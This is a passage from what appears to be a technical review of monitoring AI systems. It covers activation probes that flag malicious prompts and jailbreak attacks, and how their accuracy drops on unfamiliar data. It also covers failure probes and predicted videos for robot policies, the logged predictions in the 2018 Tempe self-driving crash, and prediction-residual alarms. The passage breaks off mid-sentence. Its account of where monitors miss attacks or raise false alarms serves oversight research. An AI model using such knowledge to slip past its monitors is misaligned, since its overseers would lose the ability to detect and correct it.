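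David and Fomin changed the input instead of the probe's coordinates. They appended a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or harmless, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. The monitoring system discards the instruction afterward, so the user's answer is unaffected. On datasets not used to fit the probe, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe had little room to improve. For HarmBench on Llama, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a probe that flags 6.8% of harmless prompts would detect about 66% of attacks instead of 40%.

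The wording of the categories hardly mattered. Asking the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either, raised the average on Llama by 3.6 points. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format makes attacks from different datasets easier to separate, but they do not claim that the probe detects harm itself. A neutral instruction to read the message carefully helped on some datasets but lowered the AUROC on one from 0.83 to 0.63. David and Fomin describe the benefit of the classification format as better ranking, not recalibration, so an engineer may still have to set a new threshold.

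A third paper, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), concerns a simpler property than harm. Models were given a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still identify the correct word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight action words. On those trials the probe's answer matched the prompt but not the model's output, so it would have misled an overseer trying to predict the model's next action.

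Ravulapalli and colleagues instead used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning. Their score is the probe's confidence when the two agree and the negative of that confidence when they disagree. On familiar data, the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. They then froze the probe and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distraction. The score's advantage averaged 0.100 across six models and was positive for every model under each change. With two changes at once, the advantage remained positive for five of the six models.

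These figures measure the probe's advantage over the model's confidence, which may have become less reliable, so they don't show that the probe's accuracy stayed constant. The task is also artificial, with one-token answers. It may still be a useful contrast with the malicious-prompt datasets, because Ravulapalli and colleagues removed the easiest shortcuts before fitting the probe. They shuffled the pairs for every prompt, so neither a particular noun nor the style of the text could reveal the answer.

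### From requests to actions

A probe for an agent's next action could be more reliable than a probe for harm, as the near-perfect predictions of multiple-choice answers suggest. People decide whether a request is malicious, regardless of what the model does with it, but the agent's next action depends on the network's own computation. By the time the agent acts, its activations must contain whatever determines the choice, even in unfamiliar conditions. However, a frozen probe also needs the network to represent that information in roughly the same way as before. The mathematics probe failed on GPT-OSS because the representation had changed too much.

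Datasets built around agents don't show whether a probe can predict what an agent will do. InjecAgent simulates the text that an agent receives from its tools, but its labels record whether that text contains an attack, not whether the agent obeys it. Fomin's probe could therefore classify every such text correctly without predicting the agent's behaviour. Kramár and colleagues likewise examined only inputs and did not test whether a probe could stop a model partway through its response.

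The prompts in these tests also stay the same whatever the model does. An agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so a robot that takes a wrong turn in an unfamiliar building will soon see even less familiar rooms. A probe could work at the first step and fail by the twentieth, and a test on separate prompts would not reveal the failure.

The results on length apply more directly. An agent that works for hours accumulates a long record of observations and actions, and only a few of them may matter to an overseer. A probe that averages over the whole record will dilute the few that matter, as it diluted the 200 attack tokens. A probe that takes the maximum will have another chance of a false alarm at every step. An overseer who tests such a probe only on short episodes, and runs no check that works without labels, could miss either problem.

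## Failure probes and predicted futures in robots under changed camera images

In robot experiments, unlike tests on fixed prompts, the agent's actions change what it sees next. Researchers have tested failure probes and predicted futures on simulated robot arms with altered camera images, but they tested the two on different robot policies. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a simulator in which an arm moves household objects to follow a written instruction. An extended version, LIBERO-Plus, changes the camera position, lighting, background and four other conditions.

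### A probe for approaching failure

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands. It has no planner, so an overseer who wants a warning of failure has to read its activations. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, did this with OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. They kept the policy frozen, ran it on five LIBERO tasks with 20 trials each, and saved one list of activations at every step. Their probe forecasts whether the robot is about to fail, but it doesn't predict what the arm will do next.

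The labels depend on a failure time $\tau$. This is the first step at which the arm grasps the wrong object, drops the right one or stops making progress, or the time limit if the episode fails without any of these. A step $t$ in a failed episode is positive if

$$0 \le \tau - t \le K$$

Mahato and Ren fitted the probe with $K = 20$ but tested it with $K = 15$, a mismatch they acknowledge was an oversight. At most 16 steps per failed episode therefore count as positive in the test.

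The researchers kept the simulated physics the same and altered the camera image in three ways: covering part of it with a black rectangle (occlusion), shifting it within the frame (camera jitter), and rescaling its colours. Occlusion cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. The researchers fitted a logistic probe on occluded episodes and applied it unchanged to episodes with camera jitter. For comparison, they scored each step by where its activations fell along the line between the average activations of failed and successful episodes.

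The table gives results for layer 16 on steps from failed episodes. AUPRC summarises precision over all thresholds. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive steps.

| Monitor | AUROC, occlusion | AUROC, jitter | AUPRC, occlusion | AUPRC, jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.689 | 0.352 | 0.062 |
| Difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.635 | 0.057 | 0.051 |

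A third monitor measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image was slightly disturbed, and used no activations. Its AUROC under occlusion was 0.496, about chance.

### Why 0.972 is weak evidence of prediction

Every test episode had the same task, starting state and random seed as an episode used to fit the probe. The image changes also depended only on the seed, task, episode number and time step, so a test run could repeat a fitting run almost exactly. A probe could then score well by recognising an arrangement of objects that it had seen about 200 steps into a run that was about to fail. Engineers normally avoid such leaks by keeping all the steps of an episode in either the fitting set or the test set, but that doesn't help when a test episode recreates a fitting episode. Mahato and Ren therefore claim only that the probe separates the steps in retrospect.

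The labels allow another shortcut. If a failed episode runs to the time limit, its positive steps are its last 16, so a step counter would separate them perfectly from all earlier steps. Activations may well encode elapsed time or task progress. How much this explains the 0.972 depends on how many failures were timeouts.

The jitter result is better evidence because the images differ from those used in fitting. It shows that the probe doesn't respond only to black rectangles, although it may still respond to poor image quality in general. But the probe lost most of its advantage over the simpler monitor. When Mahato and Ren added steps from successful episodes to the jitter test, the simpler monitor was slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.725. The test still used the same tasks, starting states and seed as the fitting data, so a test on new episodes could give lower figures.

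The policy never failed in 100 episodes with rescaled colours, so the probe had no failures to detect. The same policy failed 43 times in 100 with unaltered images, which makes this result strange, and Mahato and Ren don't explain it.

They also raised a warning when the score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs for two consecutive steps. The layer-16 probe still raised 3.32 warnings per unaltered episode. Some of these may have been correct, since the policy often fails without any image change. But if 43% of these runs also failed and each failure accounted for one warning, almost 2.9 warnings per episode would remain unexplained. The threshold came from these same runs, so the rate on new episodes could be higher or lower. Conformal methods can set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee may not hold after conditions change.

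A more demanding test would use tasks that the probe has never seen. *SAFE*, by Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), runs such a test on a failure detector fitted to the internal features of VLAs, and Mahato and Ren regard it as the closest earlier work to theirs. A detector can't pass this test by remembering individual episodes, but it could still rely on cues that all the tasks share, such as elapsed time. New tasks are also a different kind of shift from new camera images, so success on one wouldn't establish success on the other.

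### How a world action model produces a future

World action models usually start from a video generator that has learned from large video collections how scenes change, and engineers then train it to output robot actions as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, distinguish two arrangements. With $h_t$ for the current state and $a_t$ for the action, a VLA estimates $p(a_t \mid h_t)$, whereas a world action model estimates either

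$$p(h_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t) \quad\text{or}\quad p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t)\; g(a_t \mid h_t, h_{t+1})$$

In the first arrangement, the model generates the future and the action together. In the second, it generates the future first, and $g$ computes the action that would lead to it, so the predicted future serves as the robot's target.

Many of these models generate both outputs by removing noise. In training, the program mixes a clean target $x$ (compressed future frames, or a sequence of actions) with random noise $\epsilon$:

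$$x_m = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $\epsilon - x$. If the target is 2 and the noise is −1, an equal mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting half of −3 from 0.5 recovers the target, 2. At run time there is no target, so the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps, guided by the current image and the instruction.

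Predicting future frames takes time. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured 63 milliseconds per call for π0.5, a leading VLA, and 390 milliseconds for Cosmos-Policy, a world action model that uses five steps each for frames and actions. LingBot-VA, which uses 25 steps for frames and 50 for actions, took 5.2 seconds, or 0.48 seconds with a faster setting for real robots.

Unlike a planner, a world action model may generate only one future and one action sequence. Whether that future is a plan therefore depends on how the network connects it to the actions.

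### Futures that revert to the training scenes

In *ST-WAM*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined videos of the future predicted by LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM-Joint. Both models were trained only on ordinary LIBERO scenes, then given LIBERO-Plus scenes with a changed background, lighting or camera position. The predicted videos often drifted from the scene in front of the robot towards the training scenes, which the researchers call training-distribution hallucination. They inspected 30 random cases per model for each of the three changes, 180 predictions in all, and found it clearly in 70.6%.

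People who were about to propose a rival model made the judgement by hand, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. The effect is still far too common for an overseer to ignore. It also shows that an explicit readout can fail under a change that leaves the physics alone. A planner with a hand-written model and a correct starting state would have handled that change.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the encoder that compresses frames for the video generator with DINOv3, a general-purpose image encoder. They assembled 290 sets of three frames. Two frames showed the same starting scene, with identical robot and object positions, under original and altered visual conditions. The third showed the end of the task under the original conditions. The video generator's encoder placed the altered frame closer to its unaltered version than to the finished task in only 60.0% of sets,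 compared with 95.2% for DINOv3. A frozen probe also depends on encodings that stay stable when visual conditions change.

An observer can often see this failure before the arm moves by comparing the predicted video with the current camera image. For example, the video might show bare wood when the table has a striped cloth on it. The comparison requires no labels, and software could make it too. The OpenVLA probe allows no comparable check, because a score of 0.8 looks the same under camera jitter as under occlusion.

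But the comparison shows only that the model has misrepresented the scene. An error in the predicted movement may matter more, and the comparison can't reveal it. The arm can still move correctly towards the mug in a video with the wrong tablecloth, and a video that gets the tablecloth right can show a successful grasp that never happens. An overseer who used only a summary of the video, such as "the robot picks up the mug", wouldn't see the tablecloth at all.

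### Whether the actions depend on the future

Wang and colleagues made the robot's actions more robust instead of trying to correct the predicted videos. Their model, ST-WAM, learns to predict future frames in both encodings during training, but the part of the network that produces actions can read only the encodings of the current image. At run time the robot doesn't predict future frames at all. Even if an engineer switched the prediction branches back on, the predicted video would not affect the commands.

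A future generated in this way would be a second output of the same network. It might usually match the robot's behaviour, because both outputs depend on the same image and instruction, but nothing in the design would enforce the match. Suppose the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left with probability $p$ and otherwise on the right, and the network reproduces those proportions. If it draws the future and the action independently, they agree with probability

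$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 50% when $p = 0.5$ and 68% when $p = 0.8$. An overseer watching the video would see the robot pass on the left and then watch it go right, without either output being a mistake by the standard of its own training.

Training a policy to predict the future can improve it even if it generates no predictions for an overseer to read when it acts. In ST-WAM, Wang and colleagues kept the branch that predicts DINOv3 features but removed its prediction target, and success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 72.8% to 62.9%. Neither version generates a future when it acts, so the benefit came from what the network learned during training.

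Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, compared four ways of adding prediction to the same policy.

| Design | What the action module can use | At run time | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Current image and instruction | – | 71.8% |
| Implicit Future Alignment | Image features shaped by prediction in training | Predictor discarded | 74.1% |
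| Explicit Future Query | Extra tokens trained to predict | Decoder discarded | 72.9% |
| MoT Future Expert | Intermediate states of a prediction network | Network kept, output layer discarded | 76.2% |
| External World Predictor | The finished prediction | Predictor kept | 74.7% |

The first of the four designs discards its predictor and still achieves about half of the largest gain. The most robust design keeps a prediction network but discards the layer that would turn its states into a forecast. Only the fourth design feeds a finished prediction to the action module, and an overseer couldn't simply watch that prediction, because in this comparison it consists of DINOv3 features rather than pictures.

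Fast-WAM, which Yuan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2026, also learns from future video in training and skips generating it at run time. Wang and colleagues list its scores beside those of Fast-WAM-Joint, the version whose videos they inspected. On ordinary LIBERO, Fast-WAM succeeds 97.6% of the time and the joint version 98.5%. The gap is larger on LIBERO-Plus, 51.5% against 59.0%, so generating the future may help more in unfamiliar conditions. But the joint version did worse with changed backgrounds (44.9% against 53.7%) and with image noise (33.3% against 37.7%), possibly because errors in the generated future spread to the actions. Total scores aren't enough to confirm this, and the joint version did better under changed lighting and camera positions, where Wang and colleagues also found hallucinated futures.

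Some designs keep the predicted video in the computation that produces the robot's actions. In Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), *MV-WAM*, the network's action tokens always have access to the predicted frames, which gives an overseer more reason to consult them. The network can still learn to give the frames little weight, however. An engineer could test this by replacing them with frames from a different predicted future and checking whether the arm follows the replacement, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's activations.

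Isolating a robot's actions from its predicted future protects them from hallucinations, but removes the main reason to treat the prediction as a statement of what the robot will do. Connecting the two makes the prediction more informative about the actions, but also lets a false prediction cause wrong actions.

Probes may still work well on the activations of a world action model. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds more features related to future events in world action models than in VLAs. The evidence is a correlation based on uncertain feature labels, so it doesn't show that the robot acts on those features.

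### A planner that searches over predicted videos

The robot in Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), *World Action Planner*, chooses its actions by their predicted results. A general vision-language model (Gemini 3.0 Flash) first proposes a simple action, such as moving the gripper to a point above a basket, and a controller converts it into motor commands. The world model then generates a video of the predicted result, which the language model checks. In one example, the video showed a can about to hit the basket's rim, so the system raised the gripper's target. It then generated videos for several nearby targets, had the language model rank them, and executed the commands for the highest-ranked video.

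The selected target and commands are a plan readout in the full sense. The robot executes those commands because of the predicted result, and an overseer could stop the robot before it starts. The design also specifies the arm's motion in the video. The researchers compute the arm's future joint positions from the commands, draw them as a skeleton in each frame, and give these drawings to the world model, which has to predict how the objects respond.

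However, the guarantee may not hold when the system hands control to a separate learned policy, as it can for delicate steps such as grasping. The system predicts how that policy will continue from each candidate position, but during execution the policy responds to real camera images. If the real scene differs from the predicted one, the policy's commands may differ too, as with Chung and colleagues' simulated agents.

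The table gives average success rates. The planner without imagination uses the same language model and learned policy but executes its proposals without checking them in the world model.

| Method | Combined tasks | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 2.4% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Planner without imagination | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
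| World Action Planner | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

Since the last two rows differ mainly in the search over predicted videos, the predictions must have been accurate enough to improve the choices, which is indirect evidence that the readout was informative. This evidence is strongest for new layouts, where the researchers had trained the world model only on the original ones. For the new tasks, they first trained it on 50 exploratory runs in the target environment (10 failed attempts on the real robot), so those columns don't test a frozen model. None of the four settings includes a changed background or camera position, where ST-WAM's audit found hallucinations.

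Zhang, Huang and Du also break down how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one. For a single planning step, slightly simplified,

$$Q(a^*) - Q(\hat a) \;\lesssim\; h N^{-1/d} + \left[\epsilon_{\text{proposal}} - r\right]_+ + \epsilon_{\text{feedback}} + \epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{ranking}}$$

Here $Q$ is an action's true value, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the chosen one. The first term accounts for the spacing between the $N$ candidates in a local search of radius $h$ over $d$ dimensions. In three dimensions, using eight times as many candidates halves this term. The second term is zero if the first proposal lies within the distance $r$ that the search can correct. More candidates do not reduce the last three terms, which are the errors in the language model's feedback, the world model and the final ranking.

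Even when the predicted videos are correct, the language model may misjudge what they show and rank the options badly. An overseer who watches the videos could catch some of these mistakes. But when the world model is wrong, the overseer sees the same inaccurate videos as the language model, so watching them may not reveal the error.

On LIBERO tasks outside the world model's training set, the quality of its predicted third-person views fell modestly, from 23.1 to 22.1 decibels, which corresponds to roughly a quarter more squared pixel error. But pixel error weights every part of the image equally, and whether a can clears the rim of a basket may depend on very few pixels.

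### Robust policies and reliable readouts

Most published evidence on world action models concerns whether the robot completes its task. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared these models with VLAs on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for two-armed robots. The table shows success rates for the best VLA and the best world action model on each benchmark. The last column covers all seven kinds of change, including three not shown.

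| Benchmark and model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin: π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 45.6% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| RoboTwin: LingBot-VA | 92.1% | 28.9% | 36.2% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 74.2% |
| LIBERO: π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 94.6% | 85.7% |
| LIBERO: Cosmos-Policy | 98.5% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

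The world action model did better on one benchmark and the VLA on the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that pretraining on video helps models handle noise, lighting changes and extra objects, but helps much less when the camera or the arm starts in a different position. They attribute π0.5's results to its varied training data.

Training data may also explain part of LingBot-VA's success. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists a score of only 53.1% for it with changed backgrounds on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 91.3% on RoboTwin. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 27,500 RoboTwin demonstrations. Wang and colleagues describe a set of the same size in which 25,000 demonstrations have heavily randomised scenes. If LingBot-VA was also trained on that set, its training data already included changed backgrounds. Chen and colleagues found that earlier world action models lost 54 to 55 percentage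 points between RoboTwin's clean and randomised scenes, while the other policies lost 21 to 30.

Later results don't clearly favour either world action models or VLAs. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) claims that its own model, DreamZero, generalises more than twice as well as leading VLAs on real robots. *OpenWAM* (2026) finds that world action models do better in familiar conditions and VLAs in unfamiliar ones, and that enough varied data can make up for either weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, but only 60.9% when the camera moves.

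None of these success rates measures whether a predicted future was correct. In the examples Zhang, Li and colleagues show, Cosmos-Policy's predicted images stayed accurate under noise and changed lighting, and the model even removed the noise from the moving arm. With some unusual backgrounds, the images had severe spatial distortions and the wrong colours, which the researchers expect to produce inaccurate actions. Cosmos-Policy still completed 88.9% of tasks with changed backgrounds, compared with 75.8% when the camera moved. Either the distorted futures were rare, or the robot often succeeded despite them.

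These examples can't distinguish the explanations because nobody checked whether the quality of each predicted video was related to the result of its episode. That would require saving every predicted video, comparing it with the frames that followed, and reporting the error separately for successes and failures. An overseer would care most about failures in which the predicted video showed success.

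## A driving system's logged predictions in the 2018 Tempe crash

After a car killed a pedestrian, federal investigators compared what its driving system had predicted with what happened next. The robot studies did not include this kind of case-by-case comparison.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with ATG's own sensors and software, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the vehicle's data to reconstruct what the software predicted about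 her, with times given to a tenth of a second.

### How the software predicted movement

The system followed a fixed route on a detailed map and adjusted its motion plan for the objects around it. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected each object, and the software put it into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and from the object's earlier positions, its tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement, describes the rules:

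- A **vehicle** or **bicycle** in a traffic lane usually had the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic.
- A **pedestrian** away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.
- An **"other"** object had no goal either, and the software treated it as static. It counted as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

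When an object's class changed, the software ignored its tracking history and predicted its path as if the object were new.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph. The woman was walking towards that lane from the median on its left.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Tracking history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None yet |
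| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane left of the SUV | Available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and left lane, alternating | None after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane left of the SUV | Available |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | None |
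| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | None |

The software never classified the victim as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the SUV's way until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. This last prediction was only partly right, since she was walking across the SUV's lane and the system apparently predicted a bicycle travelling along it.

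A rough calculation shows how much the discarded history was worth. Let $y$ be her distance from the edge of the median. If she keeps walking at the same speed, her position $h$ seconds later is

$$\hat y(t+h) = y(t) + h\,\frac{y(t) - y(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between two observations. At 5.6 seconds she was about 10 feet from the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the lane to the left of the SUV's, which the NTSB's lane widths place about 20 feet from the median. She had therefore walked 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, and at that speed she would be about 43 feet from the median at the moment of impact. The SUV's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. The positions are approximate and a real tracker has noisier data, but two of her earlier positions were enough to predict the collision almost four seconds ahead.

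Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history and still predicted movement along the lane, presumably because the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles outweighed a few tenths of a second of sideways motion.

### A world model written by hand

The four classes, their goals and the rule about history formed a world model. The planner used them to predict where everything on the road would be when the SUV arrived, and chose the SUV's motion accordingly. ATG's engineers specified these rules themselves, unlike MuZero's model, which is learned from play. However, the classifier that supplied the labels may well have been learned.

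A hand-written model can represent only what its designers provide for. Representing the woman in Tempe required four things that this model lacked: a goal of crossing the road midblock, a person walking a bicycle across traffic, an unidentified object that moves, and an object that remains the same object after its label changes.

The road had not changed, unlike the delivery robot's route, where someone had shut a door. ATG's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalking pedestrians while the cars drove themselves. ATG used motorised dummies to train its operators for such encounters, but its software's world model did not include jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

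### Clear definitions and false predictions

Every entry in the log kept its meaning throughout. "Static" meant that the software predicted no movement, and a path along the left lane meant that it predicted movement along that lane. A frozen probe's output is not guaranteed to keep its meaning in unfamiliar conditions. Although the log's entries had fixed meanings, the software repeatedly predicted the wrong path for the pedestrian, who was walking across the road the whole time.

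The readout of the SUV's own plan was more accurate. As planned, the SUV stayed in its lane and began to slow gently for a right turn at the next junction. The only uncertainty is whether a further slowdown, planned in the last fifth of a second before impact, began before the operator took the wheel. As with the delivery robot, intent accuracy was therefore high, but outcome accuracy was very poor.

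The definitions did help afterwards, because investigators could trace each false path to a rule and engineers could change that rule. ATG added midblock crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians and made the software keep an object's history when its class changed. It then ran sensor data from the crash through the revised software. According to ATG, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing, and began braking more than four seconds before that time.

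The test is weaker evidence than it looks because ATG ran it itself, on a crash it had already studied, using software that also contained other changes. The new software classified her as a pedestrian, which the old version never did, so the test doesn't show what the two new rules would have achieved with the old, unstable labels. It also can't show how the software would handle another kind of behaviour that nobody had thought to include.

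### Whether the changing labels were a warning

A person who reads the log today sees the trouble at once, because the label keeps changing. To have been useful at the time, a warning had to come early enough for the SUV to brake. The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds just to reach its maximum. From 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the SUV would have covered 25.7 metres in that time and slowed to 15.1 m/s. The full stopping distance is then

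$$25.7 + \frac{15.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 42 \text{ metres}$$

which the SUV covered in 2.1 seconds at its normal speed. Under its own limits, then, the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, although braking a little later might still have let her get clear. It registered the emergency at 1.2 seconds. The label had already changed at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds, several times between 3.8 and 2.7, and again at 2.6, so a monitor that counted changes could have raised an alarm in time.

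It is less clear whether such a monitor would have been practical, because harmless objects might also have triggered it. A changing label shows that the classification is unreliable, but a parked bicycle behind a bush might be relabelled just as often. The NTSB's reports don't say how often the software relabelled harmless objects. Suppose a monitor slowed the car after two changes within two seconds, and one harmless object in a thousand triggered it. A car that passed 500 such objects an hour would then brake unnecessarily every two hours on average. ATG had already programmed the system to delay emergency braking for a second because it was worried about false alarms.

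The monitor would also have needed to know that the "vehicle", the "other" and the "bicycle" were the same object. Each prediction looked normal by itself, since vehicles often travel along the next lane. The sequence showed the danger, especially because the object's label kept changing as it moved closer to the SUV's lane. Comparing each predicted path with the object's next observed position would also have exposed the problem. Finally, the monitor would have needed authority to take a minor precaution, such as slowing the SUV, before the system was certain of a collision.

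The human operator could not have used the logged predictions to monitor the system. Some lasted only a tenth of a second, and her tablet showed just the route and the SUV's movement. The system gave no alert when it registered the emergency, and the first sound came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Other causes of the crash

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and did not explicitly mention the false predictions. She was streaming a television show and looked down toward the phone for about a third of the time the SUV was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes, along with the woman's decision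 to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

In an emergency, the system was designed to hold back its braking for one second, then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and plan a gentle slowdown, without using its full braking to reduce the force of the impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

ATG had also switched off Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic braking during self-driving, because the two radar systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 cases and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, the simpler system's warning would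 have come more than a second before ATG's software detected an emergency. This is a good argument for a monitor that does not share the planner's world model.

Investigators examined this log because someone died, so we can't use it to estimate how often the software's predictions were right. A developmental system from 2018 is also weak evidence about the safety of current ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the four cities studied.

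### Later cases

Newer systems have made similar errors. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Cruise traced the crash to a wrong prediction of how articulated vehicles (those with a flexible joint in the middle) move, and updated the software two days later.

Waymo had a comparable problem with a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes the defect as a possible wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. One Waymo car hit the truck, and a second hit it several minutes later (Claims Journal, 2024). Waymo began installing a fix across its fleet on December 20, 2023, nine days after it told the Phoenix police about the collisions (Waymo, 2024). As in Tempe, engineers could identify the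 wrong prediction afterwards, but the first collision did not prevent the second. Both the recall report and Waymo (2024) are the company's own accounts, and they give far less detail than the NTSB's log.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) complicates the lesson, because it describes a case in which a clear question reached a person in time. A driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary findings don't explain the wrong answer, but the car was already stopped when it sent the question, so the mistake wasn't caused by a warning that came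 too late to stop the car.

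## Detecting world-model failure from prediction errors

Each time the Tempe software predicted a wrong path for the woman, the car's sensors measured her true position a moment later. Any world model that predicts observations can be checked the same way, by comparing each prediction with the next observation, so nobody has to label anything. A probe that classifies requests as malicious can't be checked this way, because no sensor measures whether a request is malicious.

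### Residuals and surprise scores

A prediction residual is the difference between what a world model predicted and what the sensors then measured. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, compute it for each measured quantity $x$, such as a joint angle, over the next $n$ steps:

$$e_t = \frac{|\hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1}| + |\hat{x}_{t+2} - x_{t+2}| + \dots + |\hat{x}_{t+n} - x_{t+n}|}{n}$$

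Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted value and $x$ the measured one.

Averaging over all quantities gives the observation residual, and the same formula applied to rewards gives the reward residual. Their program raises an alarm when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that each forward move covers one metre. In normal runs, sensor noise and wheel slip produce one-step residuals with a mean of 0.05 m and a standard deviation of 0.02 m, so the alarm threshold is 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.11 m. The table shows a run towards the shut door. Each prediction starts from the last measured position.

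| Step | Predicted position | Measured position | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.04 m | 0.04 m | No |
| 2 | 2.04 m | 1.98 m | 0.06 m | No |
| 3 | 2.98 m | 3.03 m | 0.05 m | No |
| 4 | 4.03 m | 4.10 m | 0.07 m | No |
| 5 | 5.10 m | 5.07 m | 0.03 m | No |
| 6 | 6.07 m | 6.02 m | 0.05 m | No |
| 7 | 7.02 m | 6.03 m | 0.99 m | Yes |

The alarm goes off three steps before the robot's predicted arrival in the office, but only after the robot has pushed against the door. A residual can be computed only after the agent has acted, so it can't protect against a single irreversible mistake.

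The threshold will also produce false alarms. If normal residuals follow a bell curve, about one step in 740 exceeds the threshold by chance, or one every 37 seconds for a robot that takes 20 steps a second. Requiring two such steps in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 7.6 hours if the steps were independent, but it would delay detection by one more step.

Pixel differences are a poor residual for camera images, because a passing shadow can change more pixels than a shut door. A surprise score instead measures how much an observation changes the model's own estimate of the situation. The world models in Dreamer, a family of game-playing and robot-control agents, compute two probability distributions over the current latent state $z_t$. The prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ uses only the history $h_t$, and the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ also uses the new observation $x_t$.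 The surprise score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

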